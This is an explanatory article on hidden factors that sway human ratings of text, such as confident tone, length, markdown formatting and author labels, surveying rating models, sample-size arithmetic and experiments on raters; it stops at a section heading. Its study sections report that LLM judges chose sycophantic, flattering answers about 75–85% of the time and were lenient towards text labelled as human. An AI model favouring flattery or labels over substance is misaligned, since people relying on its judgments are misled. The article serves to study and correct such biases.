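# Hidden factors in human ratings of language: finding them, judging them and controlling them

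## How people rate text, and what a hidden factor is

In human evaluation of language, people read texts and judge them, usually to compare the writers or computer systems that produced them. Teachers use it to grade essays, examination boards use it to score language tests, and researchers use it to decide which text-generating system is better. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. People judged the output in 43% of the papers from 2025. A large language model, known in this role as an LLM judge, did so in 46%, but only 16% of that year's papers checked the model's judgments against human ones. Human ratings are therefore used both to evaluate systems and to check the LLM judges that now do much of the rating, so a flaw in the ratings affects both.

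Raters respond to more than the quality they are asked to rate. Someone scoring accuracy also notices when an answer is long, neatly formatted or confidently worded, and any of these can change the score.

### Rating tasks and their criteria

Most evaluations use one of three tasks. With a rating scale, a person reads a summary of a news story and rates its fluency from 1 to 5. In error marking, the person reads that the Treaty of Versailles dates from 1918, remembers that the year was 1919, and ticks yes for "contains a factual error". In a pairwise comparison, the person reads two answers to a question about descaling a kettle and picks the better one.

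All of these record an impression of the text. Another approach is to measure what happens to people who use it, for instance whether a clerk answers letters faster with machine-drafted replies. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, call this extrinsic evaluation, and call evaluation of the text alone intrinsic. They cite a 2015 count in which about three quarters of published systems relied on intrinsic evaluation. People's impressions can differ from their results. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, describe an experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a single level.

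The criterion is the quality that raters are asked to judge, which can be as narrow as factual accuracy or as broad as overall helpfulness. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that quality. The term comes from psychology and the social sciences, where a construct is something that nobody can observe directly and an indicator is an observable stand-in for it. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example of two thermometers. Each reading is the true temperature multiplied by some weight, plus an error that is independent of the other thermometer's error. A rating is also an indicator. It can miss part of the quality, as when raters judge advice that they never try. It can also reflect something that isn't part of the quality, which is the danger with hidden factors.

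Reliability is how closely ratings agree when the same person repeats them or when different people rate the same text. Human ratings are often unreliable. Elangovan and colleagues cite work on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they re-rated an item after a short interval, and they note that ratings in the middle of a scale are less stable than extreme ones. Ratings can also be reliable without being valid. If raters scored accuracy by counting the words in each answer, they would agree perfectly but would be measuring length instead of accuracy.

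A hidden factor is anything that systematically moves ratings but is not part of the stated criterion. A rater who is tired one day only adds noise, but bullet points are a hidden factor if raters give answers that contain them half a point more on average. A hidden factor can be easy to see, as length is, because "hidden" means only that the criterion does not include it. Its influence is not necessarily a mistake. If the criterion is overall helpfulness, a clear layout may be part of what helps.

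Whether to remove an influence depends largely on its place in the chain of causes. Suppose system A writes longer answers than system B, and raters like long answers whatever they contain. Length is then a confounder, because it is associated with the thing being compared (the system) and also affects the rating, so an evaluator can mistake its effect for a difference in quality. Now suppose A's answers are longer because they include the intermediate steps of a calculation, which make them easier to follow. Length is then a mediator, a property through which real quality affects the rating, and an analyst who removes the effect of length also removes the effect of that quality. A feature can be both at once, and an analyst cannot tell in what proportions from the ratings alone.

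### Three routes into a rating

Some hidden factors are properties of the text, such as its length, formatting, tone and number of citations. Concealing the author does not remove these factors.

Other factors consist of information about the source. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male college students graded an essay, believing they knew who had written it. They gave substantially higher marks when the supposed writer was an attractive woman than an unattractive one, and the gap was widest for a poor essay. The students had the whole essay in front of them, so they were not guessing at something they could not see. An evaluator can often prevent this influence by withholding the writer's name, provided that the text does not reveal who wrote it.

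The remaining route is spillover from another criterion. A rater scoring fluency likes the prose, then scores accuracy higher than she would have if the prose were clumsy. This happens in the rater's own judgment, so its size may depend on the form's other questions and their order. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century as the halo effect, in which a general impression, or the judgment of one quality, influences ratings of other qualities.

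### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), he concluded that raters think of a person as rather good or rather inferior in general, and tend "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling". His evidence was that ratings of supposedly separate qualities were correlated. For one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets, the correlations were between .51 and .64, according to Thorndike's figures in *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from the 1920s.

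Correlations of this sort don't by themselves show that one judgment influenced another. Nisbett and Wilson point out that the qualities may really go together; pleasant people may on average be better looking. Differences in taste among raters can produce the same pattern. A football player might like hearty manners and brawn, while a drama student likes wit and a lean build. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both raters will show a positive correlation between liking and looks, although neither judgment has influenced the other. Only an experiment can separate these possibilities.

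Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews, each about seven minutes long, with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked French accent. In one he was warm and respectful of students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. The students rated how much they would like him, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, all on eight-point scales. Mean liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, while the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

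Perhaps he simply smiled more when he was playing the warm teacher. To check, the experimenters showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. (A silent film cannot do the same for the accent, so that result rests on the assumption that he spoke alike in both.)

The students' beliefs about their own ratings matter most for anyone running an evaluation. Most of those asked said that their liking for the teacher had not affected their other ratings. Students in the cold group had the causation backwards, reporting that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concede that these students may have been partly right, since an accent can be unattractive in itself. Even when an experimenter pressed them, most students kept denying any influence, some heatedly. Raters'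 replies to a question such as "Did the length of the answer affect your rating?" are therefore poor evidence either way.

The halo effect in ratings of instructors could plausibly extend to ratings of text, but this needs its own evidence. Elangovan and colleagues argue that readers take prose to be true when it is easy to process, and they regard this as a halo effect. They found that 9 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals had used impression-based rating scales to assess whether a language model's answers were correct and complete, and such an effect would do the most harm in these assessments. However, Gehrmann and colleagues report an analysis of a 2004 summarization dataset in which ratings of language quality were almost uncorrelated with ratings of coverage (how much of the source's meaning the summary kept). Summaries did need good language to reach high coverage scores,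 but a strong general halo should still have produced a correlation, unless the two qualities were in fact negatively related. It is therefore better to check each evaluation for spillover than to assume it.

### A simple model of a rating

A short equation keeps these influences apart. For text $i$ and rater $j$,

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = Q_i + H_i + S_j + e_{ij}$$

where $Q_i$ is the text's quality on the criterion, $H_i$ is the effect of the hidden factor, $S_j$ is rater severity (how much more strictly or leniently this rater scores than others do on the same texts, with a minus sign for strict raters), and $e_{ij}$ is noise. If a text deserves a 3, its length earns it half a point, the rater is a point stricter than most, and a good mood adds 0.2, the rating comes to 2.7.

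Versions of this equation have a long history in testing. Houston, Raymond and Svec (1991), in *Adjustments for Rater Effects in Performance Assessment*, write a rating as true score plus rater effect plus random error. Recent work on language models uses a relative of it, the many-facet Rasch model, which deals in probabilities because ratings come in steps. In the form that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries, the log-odds that a rater gives the next higher score are

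$$\theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

that is, the latent quality of the summary, minus the severity of the rater, minus the difficulty of scoring high on the dimension in question, minus a threshold for that step of the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the same family of models for a ten-item survey on hateful comments.

None of these versions has a term for $H_i$, because they are designed to handle differences between raters. If every rater favours long summaries to the same extent, a long summary gets the same boost from each of them, and the fitted model counts that boost as part of $\theta_i$. The estimate labelled "latent quality" then includes the effect of length as well as quality. Modelling rater severity more carefully does not separate the two. For that, the analyst needs information from outside the ratings, such as a measurement of length or an experiment that varies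 it.

The additive form simplifies two things. A factor sways some raters more than others, so $H_i$ is an average over raters. The effect may also depend on the quality of the text. Landy and Sigall's essay graders, for example, were swayed most when the essay was poor.

### Why more raters do not help, and why agreement proves little

When ratings are averaged over $n$ raters, the noise terms largely cancel because they are as often positive as negative, and their standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If it is one point for a single rater, it is half a point for four raters and a tenth of a point for a hundred. $H_i$ is the same in every rating, so averaging doesn't change it. A half-point effect of length is still half a point with a hundred raters, but it now stands out from the noise and looks like a solid finding.

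Raters' severity doesn't affect comparisons between texts when the same people rate every text, because their average severity is the same for all of them. When different people rate different texts, some texts get more lenient raters than others. Houston and colleagues simulated this situation and found that three statistical corrections for severity all recovered the true scores better than plain averaging. Pairwise comparison removes severity because one person judges both texts, but it removes the hidden factor only if both texts have the same amount of it.

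Reliability rises with each added rater. Houston and colleagues note that if a single rating has a reliability of .50, the average of two has .67, of four .80 and of six .86. The formula behind these figures compares stable differences between texts with noise, and differences in $H_i$ are perfectly stable, so they count towards reliability. An evaluator who adds raters until the coefficient is high enough may have precisely measured quality plus length.

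Agreement between raters has the same weakness. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, divide the systematic part of a set of judgments into true variance and a bias that the judges share, and they show how much can turn on the division. Their index of agreement is

$$1 - \frac{\text{observed variance}}{\text{variance expected without real agreement}}$$

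On a five-point scale, purely random answers have a variance of 2. In one example from James and colleagues, ten judges' ratings bunch near the top of the scale with a variance of 0.28, which gives an index of .86 if random answers are the baseline. But judges in this setting might be so lenient by habit that their answers would bunch near the top, with a variance of 0.44, even if they agreed about nothing. With that baseline, the index for the same ten ratings is .36. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which figure is right, and James and colleagues advise looking for other evidence, such as objective measures or independent expert judgments.

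White (2025), in *What is in a Score?*, similarly found that rater error in observers' scores of classroom teaching was largely systematic, and that the usual analyses of agreement missed some of it. In terms of Porada's thermometers, both are hanging in the sun, so they agree to a tenth of a degree but read too high.

### An example with missed errors

An invented case shows how a hidden factor can reverse a ranking. Systems A and B answer factual questions, and each makes an error in 20% of its answers. A words its answers confidently, while B hedges. Raters miss 30% of A's errors but only 10% of B's, since experiments suggest that people overlook more errors in confident prose. In the last row of the table, B's true error rate is lowered to 17%, but raters still find more errors in B's answers than in A's.

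| System | True error rate | Share of errors missed | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, confident | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| B, hedged | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| B, improved | 17% | 10% | 15.3% |

Two equally accurate systems differ by four points in the reported figures. Raters rank the improved B below A even though it is more accurate. To match A in the reported figures, B would have to lower its true error rate to about 15.6%, or 22% fewer errors than A makes.

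Collecting more answers increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. With 1,000 answers from each system, the gap between 14% and 18% is about 2.4 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test of significance, and with 10,000 answers from each it is nearly eight.

Whether extra raters help depends on how the evaluator combines their marks. Averaging the reported rates leaves them at 14% and 18%. Suppose three raters read each answer and miss errors independently of one another. If an error counts when at least two of them mark it, the rates become 15.7% for A and 16.5% for the improved B, which is still the wrong order. If one mark is enough, the rates become 19.5% and 17.0%, which is the right order, but in practice this rule also counts every false alarm. It also works only because the misses are independent. If a confident tone makes all the raters miss the same errors, the second and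 third raters find nothing new and the reported rates don't change. The evaluator can't tell from the marks alone how many errors everyone missed, and needs answers whose errors are already known to find out.

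## Testing a suspected factor by changing the text

Ratings collected in the ordinary way rarely show which property of a text influenced them, because the properties tend to occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed website where visitors compare two anonymous answers from language models. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. If longer answers win, visitors may like the length, the lists, the bold text or the extra content, and the votes fit all four explanations.

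Statistical corrections, such as the one for length, can partly separate a factor's effect from the effect of quality, but only for properties that somebody thought to measure. An experimenter can instead take a text, change the suspected property and leave the rest alone. If comparable raters judge both versions, quality and rater severity cancel out on average, leaving the effect of the factor. This works only if quality is the same in both versions, and most of the effort goes into making sure of that.

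### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator suspects that bulleted lists raise ratings of accuracy. She should start by naming the factor narrowly. "Formatting" covers bullets, headings, bold text and tables, and an experiment that changes them all together can't show which one matters. The criterion needs the same care, since people may find lists easier to read without thinking them any more accurate. (If the suspected factor is the author's name, the text stays as it is and only the label changes.)

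Next she makes two versions of each text. Editing by hand is slow but lets her check that the facts stay the same. Language models are faster but less exact, particularly when removing things. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had a model, GPT-5-mini, score rewrites from 1 to 10. With simple instructions, rewrites that added a feature scored 9.38 and those that removed one scored 7.97, although a more elaborate method raised the removal score to 9.32. Adding the bullets to plain text is therefore safer than removing them from bulleted text. Because a model gave these scores, someone should still read a sample of the rewrites.

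Then she checks that the edit changed the factor as intended. In *Judging the Judges*, a study of LLM judges, Soumik (2026) had a model expand short answers to 50 questions, but 16 of the expanded answers were shorter than the originals. Soumik's first analysis used each answer's position instead of its actual length, and it overstated how much the judges responded to length until he corrected it. A word count is enough to check length, but checking tone requires people to rate it, and they should not be the people who rate accuracy.

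The researcher also has to check that the edit did not change the text's true quality. Turning a paragraph into bullets can drop an "unless" that the advice depends on. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" can turn a true claim into a false one. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how language models distort certainty in this way when they rewrite text. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check the facts in both versions.

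Length is hard to test this way because adding words also changes the content. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the longer answer was really better. He made the shorter answers by cutting full ones to about 40% of their length, stopping at the end of a sentence. A judge who picks the longer text both in these pairs and in pairs where the extra words are filler is probably responding to length, while one who picks it only when it is more complete is responding to content.

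The raters should not know what has changed. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, participants judged which of two texts made a claim more confidently, and the experimenters did not tell them that a person had written one and a language model the other. They also randomized the order of the items and which text appeared on the left. With a rating scale, the evaluator can show each rater only one version of each text. For example, half the raters see the bulleted version of text 1 and the plain version of text 2, and the other half see the reverse. Each rater then sees both formats without reading the same content twice. Pairwise comparison doesn't hide the change as well, because raters see the two versions side by side.

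Finally, she compares the ratings with a standard that does not depend on the raters. She can plant known errors in the texts, have experts check the facts, or have the texts written at different levels of quality. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. When practising lawyers chose between two documents, they agreed with the intended order in 67% of judgments, compared with 54% when lawyers scored each document on a checklist. This kind of standard needs checking too, because an instruction that lowers quality may also shorten the text.

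If the edit did change true quality, an independent standard can still rescue the experiment. Write $R$ for the error rate that raters report and $T$ for the true error rate, with 1 for the altered version and 0 for the other. The effect on the ratings is then

$$(R_1 - T_1) - (R_0 - T_0)$$

The evaluator measures how far the raters are off for each version and asks whether the edit changed that distance.

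### Rewriting twice

Language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. A model asked to add technical terms to an answer will probably correct the typos as well, so raters who prefer the new version may be responding to the spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a solution designed for testing reward models, which are trained on human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers use reward models to train other models.

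Their method is to rewrite the answer a second time, in the opposite direction, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let $a$ be the effect of the technical terms on the score and $c$ the effect of the corrected typos. Then

$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{original} = a + c$$

$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{second rewrite} = (a + c) - c = a$$

Both rewrites have clean spelling, so typos don't affect the comparison. Reber and colleagues showed that a model can change more than it was asked to. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, reverse the sentiment of a set of answers and then reverse it again. If the model had changed nothing else, the answers would have got their original scores back, but the scores had shifted.

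The cancellation assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score without interacting with the feature under test. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions under which the method provably works, without claiming that rewriting always meets them. They can fail. For example, a model will add qualifications to make an answer more cautious and delete them to make it more assertive, so the two rewrites differ in length as well as tone. The test is also less realistic, because raters no longer see any text that a system produced in normal use.

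### Ten error types and one overall score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) set the pattern for testing human raters of language models in this way. The models it used are long superseded, so the error rates have little bearing on current systems, but the findings about how raters behave may still apply.

Their first experiment tested which errors an overall quality score reflects. They collected a total of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four models or taken from human reference texts. One group of paid online workers marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error, including factual errors, inconsistency with the request, irrelevance, repetition and refusal to answer a reasonable request. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

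Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, a linear regression that shrinks its weights and sets the weakest to zero. Each weight is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had by far the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, so this result doesn't mean that raters are indifferent to, say, harmful content.

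The low weight for factual errors shows that an overall score is a poor detector of them, but it doesn't show whether raters care little about these errors or fail to notice them. The regression used the errors that other workers had marked. If those workers missed most of the factual errors, many texts counted as accurate were not, which would pull the weight towards zero even if raters penalize the errors they notice. Agreement between workers was .94 for refusals, which are obvious, but only .64 for factual errors, which suggests that factual errors are harder to spot.

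### Mismatched answers

As an attention check, the experimenters sometimes showed raters two answers from the same model, one of which had been written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

These answers also gave an unplanned test of whether people can judge one quality at a time. Pairing an answer with the wrong request makes it irrelevant and inconsistent with that request, but no less factual and no more likely to contradict itself. Raters were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request and to pass a correct but off-topic answer on factual accuracy. They still rated the mismatched answers as worse on both factual accuracy and self-contradiction. Ratings of repetition, refusal and formatting were unaffected.

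Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters form an early impression that an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it. This is reasonable, but some raters may have had a more literal reason for marking errors. If a description of a rucksack appears under the specifications of a tent, a reader could take it as a set of false claims about the tent. That would explain the marks for factual error better than the marks for self-contradiction, because moving an answer doesn't make it contradict itself.

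### Cautious and assertive answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested two suspected factors, the assertiveness and complexity of the language. They had five models write 1,500 answers, some with no added instruction and the rest with one of four. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic. The other three were to use an authoritative and persuasive tone, to use short words suited to a child, and to use the technical language of an expert. Raters did not see the instructions.

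One group rated overall quality, another rated errors, and a third rated tone and complexity. Using separate groups was wise, because people who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that were more closely tied to those errors than other people's were. The tone ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although raters also tended to find the simply worded answers less assertive.

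Because the instructions might have changed the real number of errors, the authors checked 300 answers themselves for each error type. The table gives the share of answers in which the workers and the authors found an error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, workers | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
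| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers reported factual errors in three times as many cautious answers as assertive ones, but the authors found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones. An evaluator with only the workers' marks would have wrongly judged the cautious style less accurate. Compared with the authors' figures, the workers' error rates were 5.4 points too low for cautious answers and about 22 points too low for assertive ones, so the change in tone made a difference of 17 points.

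Complexity had no such effect on the workers' reports of factual errors, which were about the same for simple and complex language. It did affect their reports of repetition. The authors found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, while the workers reported it in 3.2%.

The workers missed most factual errors whatever the tone, and their working conditions may be part of the reason. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence per pair of answers. Median pay across the study was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error. Better-paid or specialist raters would presumably catch more. They might also be less easily swayed by tone, but the experiment didn't test that.

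Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68), and complexity somewhat less strongly (0.53). Different people rated overall quality than rated assertiveness and complexity, so no single rater's general impression can have produced the correlations. Their cause is still unclear, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. Assertive answers may seem better, or good answers may seem more assertive. The form made the cause harder to identify by asking how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, since a persuasive answer is often a good one.

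### What the tone instructions also changed

The study has two weaknesses that matter for anyone copying its design. First, the authors served as the experts. They knew the hypothesis, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Second, they checked few answers. If the 300 answers were divided evenly over the five conditions, each condition had 60, and the published rates would fit 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. On those counts, the 17-point difference is a little over two standard errors. The corresponding difference between assertive answers and those with no instruction is only about 6 points, which could easily be chance. The study therefore supports the contrast between the two extremes of tone reasonably well, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that an assertive tone makes raters worse than they are with ordinary answers.

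The other weakness is that the instructions changed more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% with no instruction to 24% with the cautious one. The authors left refusals out of the main comparison and report that including them would not have changed the conclusions much. But the remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims to get wrong. In one example, the response to a question about making sloe gin disclaimed knowledge of it and gave instructions for ordinary gin instead. Comparing the workers with the authors corrects for the different number of errors, but not for the possibility that errors are easier to spot in a short answer. A cleaner test would edit only the hedges and intensifiers in finished answers, leaving every factual claim in place.

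### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to this by editing finished answers. They tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to have less. Raters compared the two rewrites, as in Reber and colleagues' method.

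Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous answers. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online workers, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The table shows how often human majorities, and four reward models on average, chose the version with more of the feature.

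| Feature increased | Human majorities | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly below the human rate |
| Vagueness | well below the reward models | about 61% |

Three LLM judges also took the test, and they chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time.

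In the edited pairs, people disliked added length and strongly disliked added jargon. In uncontrolled data, by contrast, Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data and found that when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the edited pairs. The most likely explanation is confounding, because long or technical answers in ordinary data often contain more information, which raters want. But the questions and raters also differed between the two datasets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature may simply be more noticeable when it is the main difference between two texts. A side-by-side test may therefore not show how people react to the same feature when it is one of many.

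Some of the edits also changed more than the factor being tested. In the published example of added length, a one-line answer about exercise becomes a convoluted sentence that mentions cortisol and recommends at least 30 minutes a day, which adds jargon and facts as well as length. For vagueness, the less vague version goes into more depth on one point, so raters who preferred it may just have recognized a better answer. The printed instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but it means readers can't check from the paper how the structure pairs were made.

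Another concern is that raters were instructed to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify each choice in writing. Mentioning formatting reveals part of what a test of structure is about, and people who have to justify their choices may choose differently from casual readers. Raters also gave only overall preferences, not accuracy ratings, so the results don't rule out that length can inflate accuracy scores.

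Majority votes make preferences look stronger than they are in individuals. If each of three people independently chooses the longer answer with probability $p$, the majority chooses it with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. A majority rate of 33.7% corresponds to an individual rate of about 39%, assuming all pairs are alike. People were also less united than the agreement figures suggest. On the scale that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. (Raters could also declare a tie, which lowers the figure that chance would produce.)

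### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends mainly on how small an effect the evaluator wants to be able to find. If a factor has no effect, raters should choose the altered version 50% of the time. Suppose they really choose it with probability $p$. The usual convention is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The number of independent pairs is then approximately

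$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift from 50% to 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 195 pairs. For a shift to 55% the top is hardly different, but the divisor is half as large, so the answer is about 780. Each halving of the effect roughly quadruples the work.

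With 100 pairs, as in the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the smallest shift that a test will reliably detect is from 50% to about 64%. Their findings on length and jargon are far enough from 50% that 100 pairs were sufficient. For sycophancy, 85 pairs remained after they removed ties and split votes, and the result of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 61%. Raters may well have had a modest preference for or against sycophancy that the experiment was too small to detect. To show that a factor makes little difference, an evaluator needs a narrow confidence interval around 50%, and an interval of plus or minus five points requires about 385 pairs.

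These figures assume that every judgment is about a new pair. Three people judging the same 65 pairs produce 195 judgments, but if one pair is badly edited, all three react to the same flaw. The standard adjustment divides the number of judgments by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgments per pair and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With three judgments per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the 195 judgments provide about as much information as 122 independent ones. Judgments can also be correlated when each rater judges many pairs, so one person who strongly prefers lists can skew the result. An evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more from adding pairs and raters than from repeating judgments of the same pairs.

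### A markdown test with 30 pairs

*Judging the Judges* compares plain prose with the same content in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullets and bold text in chatbot answers. Four of the five LLM judges strongly preferred the markdown. To test whether people do too, Soumik and a volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs, with the markdown version's position randomized, and chose the answer they would rather read and use.

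In Soumik's paper, one rater chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, or 57% overall. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. The four judges chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and Soumik concludes that the judges' preference is a bias and not a response to better readability.

The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could reflect anything from a slight preference for prose (choosing markdown 44% of the time) to a strong preference for markdown (70%). The gap between people and the most extreme judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, is too large to be explained by chance in which pairs were chosen. Llama 3.3, at 73%, is barely outside the human range. The margin covers only chance variation in 60 verdicts, not differences between people. There is very little evidence about those differences because the study had only two annotators,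 one of whom was its author.

Soumik excluded the answers of a second volunteer, who had picked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the positions were random, these answers came to 14 choices for markdown and 16 for prose, so including them would have done little harm. If the markdown version had always come first, they would have added 30 votes for markdown and raised the overall figure from 57% to 71%.

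A test with thirty pairs has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and can reliably detect only a preference of about 75% or more. Distinguishing a true preference of 57% from no preference would take about 400 independent pairs, judged by many more than two people.

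## Testing whether raters respond to the author's name or reputation

Testing whether an author's name influences raters avoids the hardest problem of the rewriting experiments, because nobody edits the text. The label is the difficult part instead, because "By a prize-winning novelist" implies more than human authorship, and some raters will not notice the label or believe it.

### The label-swap design

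Suppose raters compare a person's text with a language model's and choose the better one. One group sees no author labels, another sees correct ones, and the rest see them swapped.

If raters with correct labels prefer the person's text, they may be responding to the label or to better writing. Reversing the labels separates the two. Let $d$ be how strongly raters prefer the model's text for its content, and let $b$ be the advantage a text gains from having the human label instead of the AI label. On a scale where these add up, such as log-odds, the preference for the model's text is

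$$\text{no labels: } d \qquad \text{correct: } d - b \qquad \text{reversed: } d + b$$

Subtracting the correctly labelled result from the reversed one leaves $2b$. The quality of the texts cancels out, so it doesn't need to be measured. The label effect counts twice because the swap takes the human label away from one text and gives it to the other. If each person rates a single text instead, changing the label shifts the rating by only $b$, so results from the two kinds of experiment are not directly comparable.

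The unlabelled group shows what people choose when they aren't told the source, but it is a less clean comparison because raters without labels may guess who wrote what and may also work differently. In the experiment described next, they took 116 seconds to reach a verdict, compared with about 90 seconds for raters who saw labels.

### Thirty exercises in style

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, applied this design to literary style. Their human texts were 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 online participants saw five pairs and chose the version in each that better captured the style. Thirteen LLM judges did the same task. The table shows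 how often each group chose GPT-4's text.

| Labels | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Reversed minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered the preference for GPT-4's text by 7.5 points, which turned its modest lead into a rough tie, and reversed labels raised it by 6.2 points. The two changes are nearly equal in size, as the simple model predicts. In a case like this one, an evaluator who shows correct labels instead of hiding them should therefore expect a change of about 7 points, half the 14-point difference between correct and reversed labels. People who saw labels chose whichever text was labelled as human about 57% of the time.

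The published margins of error are somewhat too narrow. They match a calculation that treats every choice as coming from a different person, although each participant made five. If each participant's choices were correlated at 0.3, the true margins would be about 50% wider. The 13.7-point shift would still be four standard errors from zero, so the main result would still hold.

It is harder to tell which styles are most open to the effect, because only about 30 people judged each style under each labelling. The largest shifts, of 31 to 33 points, are no larger than chance would produce among 30 styles with the same true effect. In the exercise that bans the letter "e", the shift went the other way. GPT-4 had broken the rule nine times, and 12 of 31 people chose its text when it had the AI label, but only 6 of 33 did when it had the human label. This result is nearly three standard errors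 below the average, which suggests, but does not prove, that labels influence people less when they can check the criterion for themselves. The LLM judges, by contrast, were far more lenient about the broken rule when the text had the human label.

### A famous author in the label

The human label, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", named a published author and his translator, while the AI label, "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", named a commercial product. Part of the shift may therefore be due to respect for literary reputation rather than a preference for people over machines.

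Haverals and Martin recognized this and ran two follow-ups. One used the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and the other set an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. Both produced shifts of similar size, but only LLM judges took part. Their indifference to Queneau's fame is little evidence of whether it impressed people.

Most participants (69%) were not already familiar with the book, and excluding those who knew it did not remove the effect, so recognition of the passages can't fully explain it. Prestige still might, because a name followed by a translator's credit suggests serious literature even to someone who has never heard of Queneau. To test for prestige, an experimenter would also have to show people an unknown human name. An evaluator who only wants to know whether to hide the names can use the result as it stands.

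### Reasons that changed with the label

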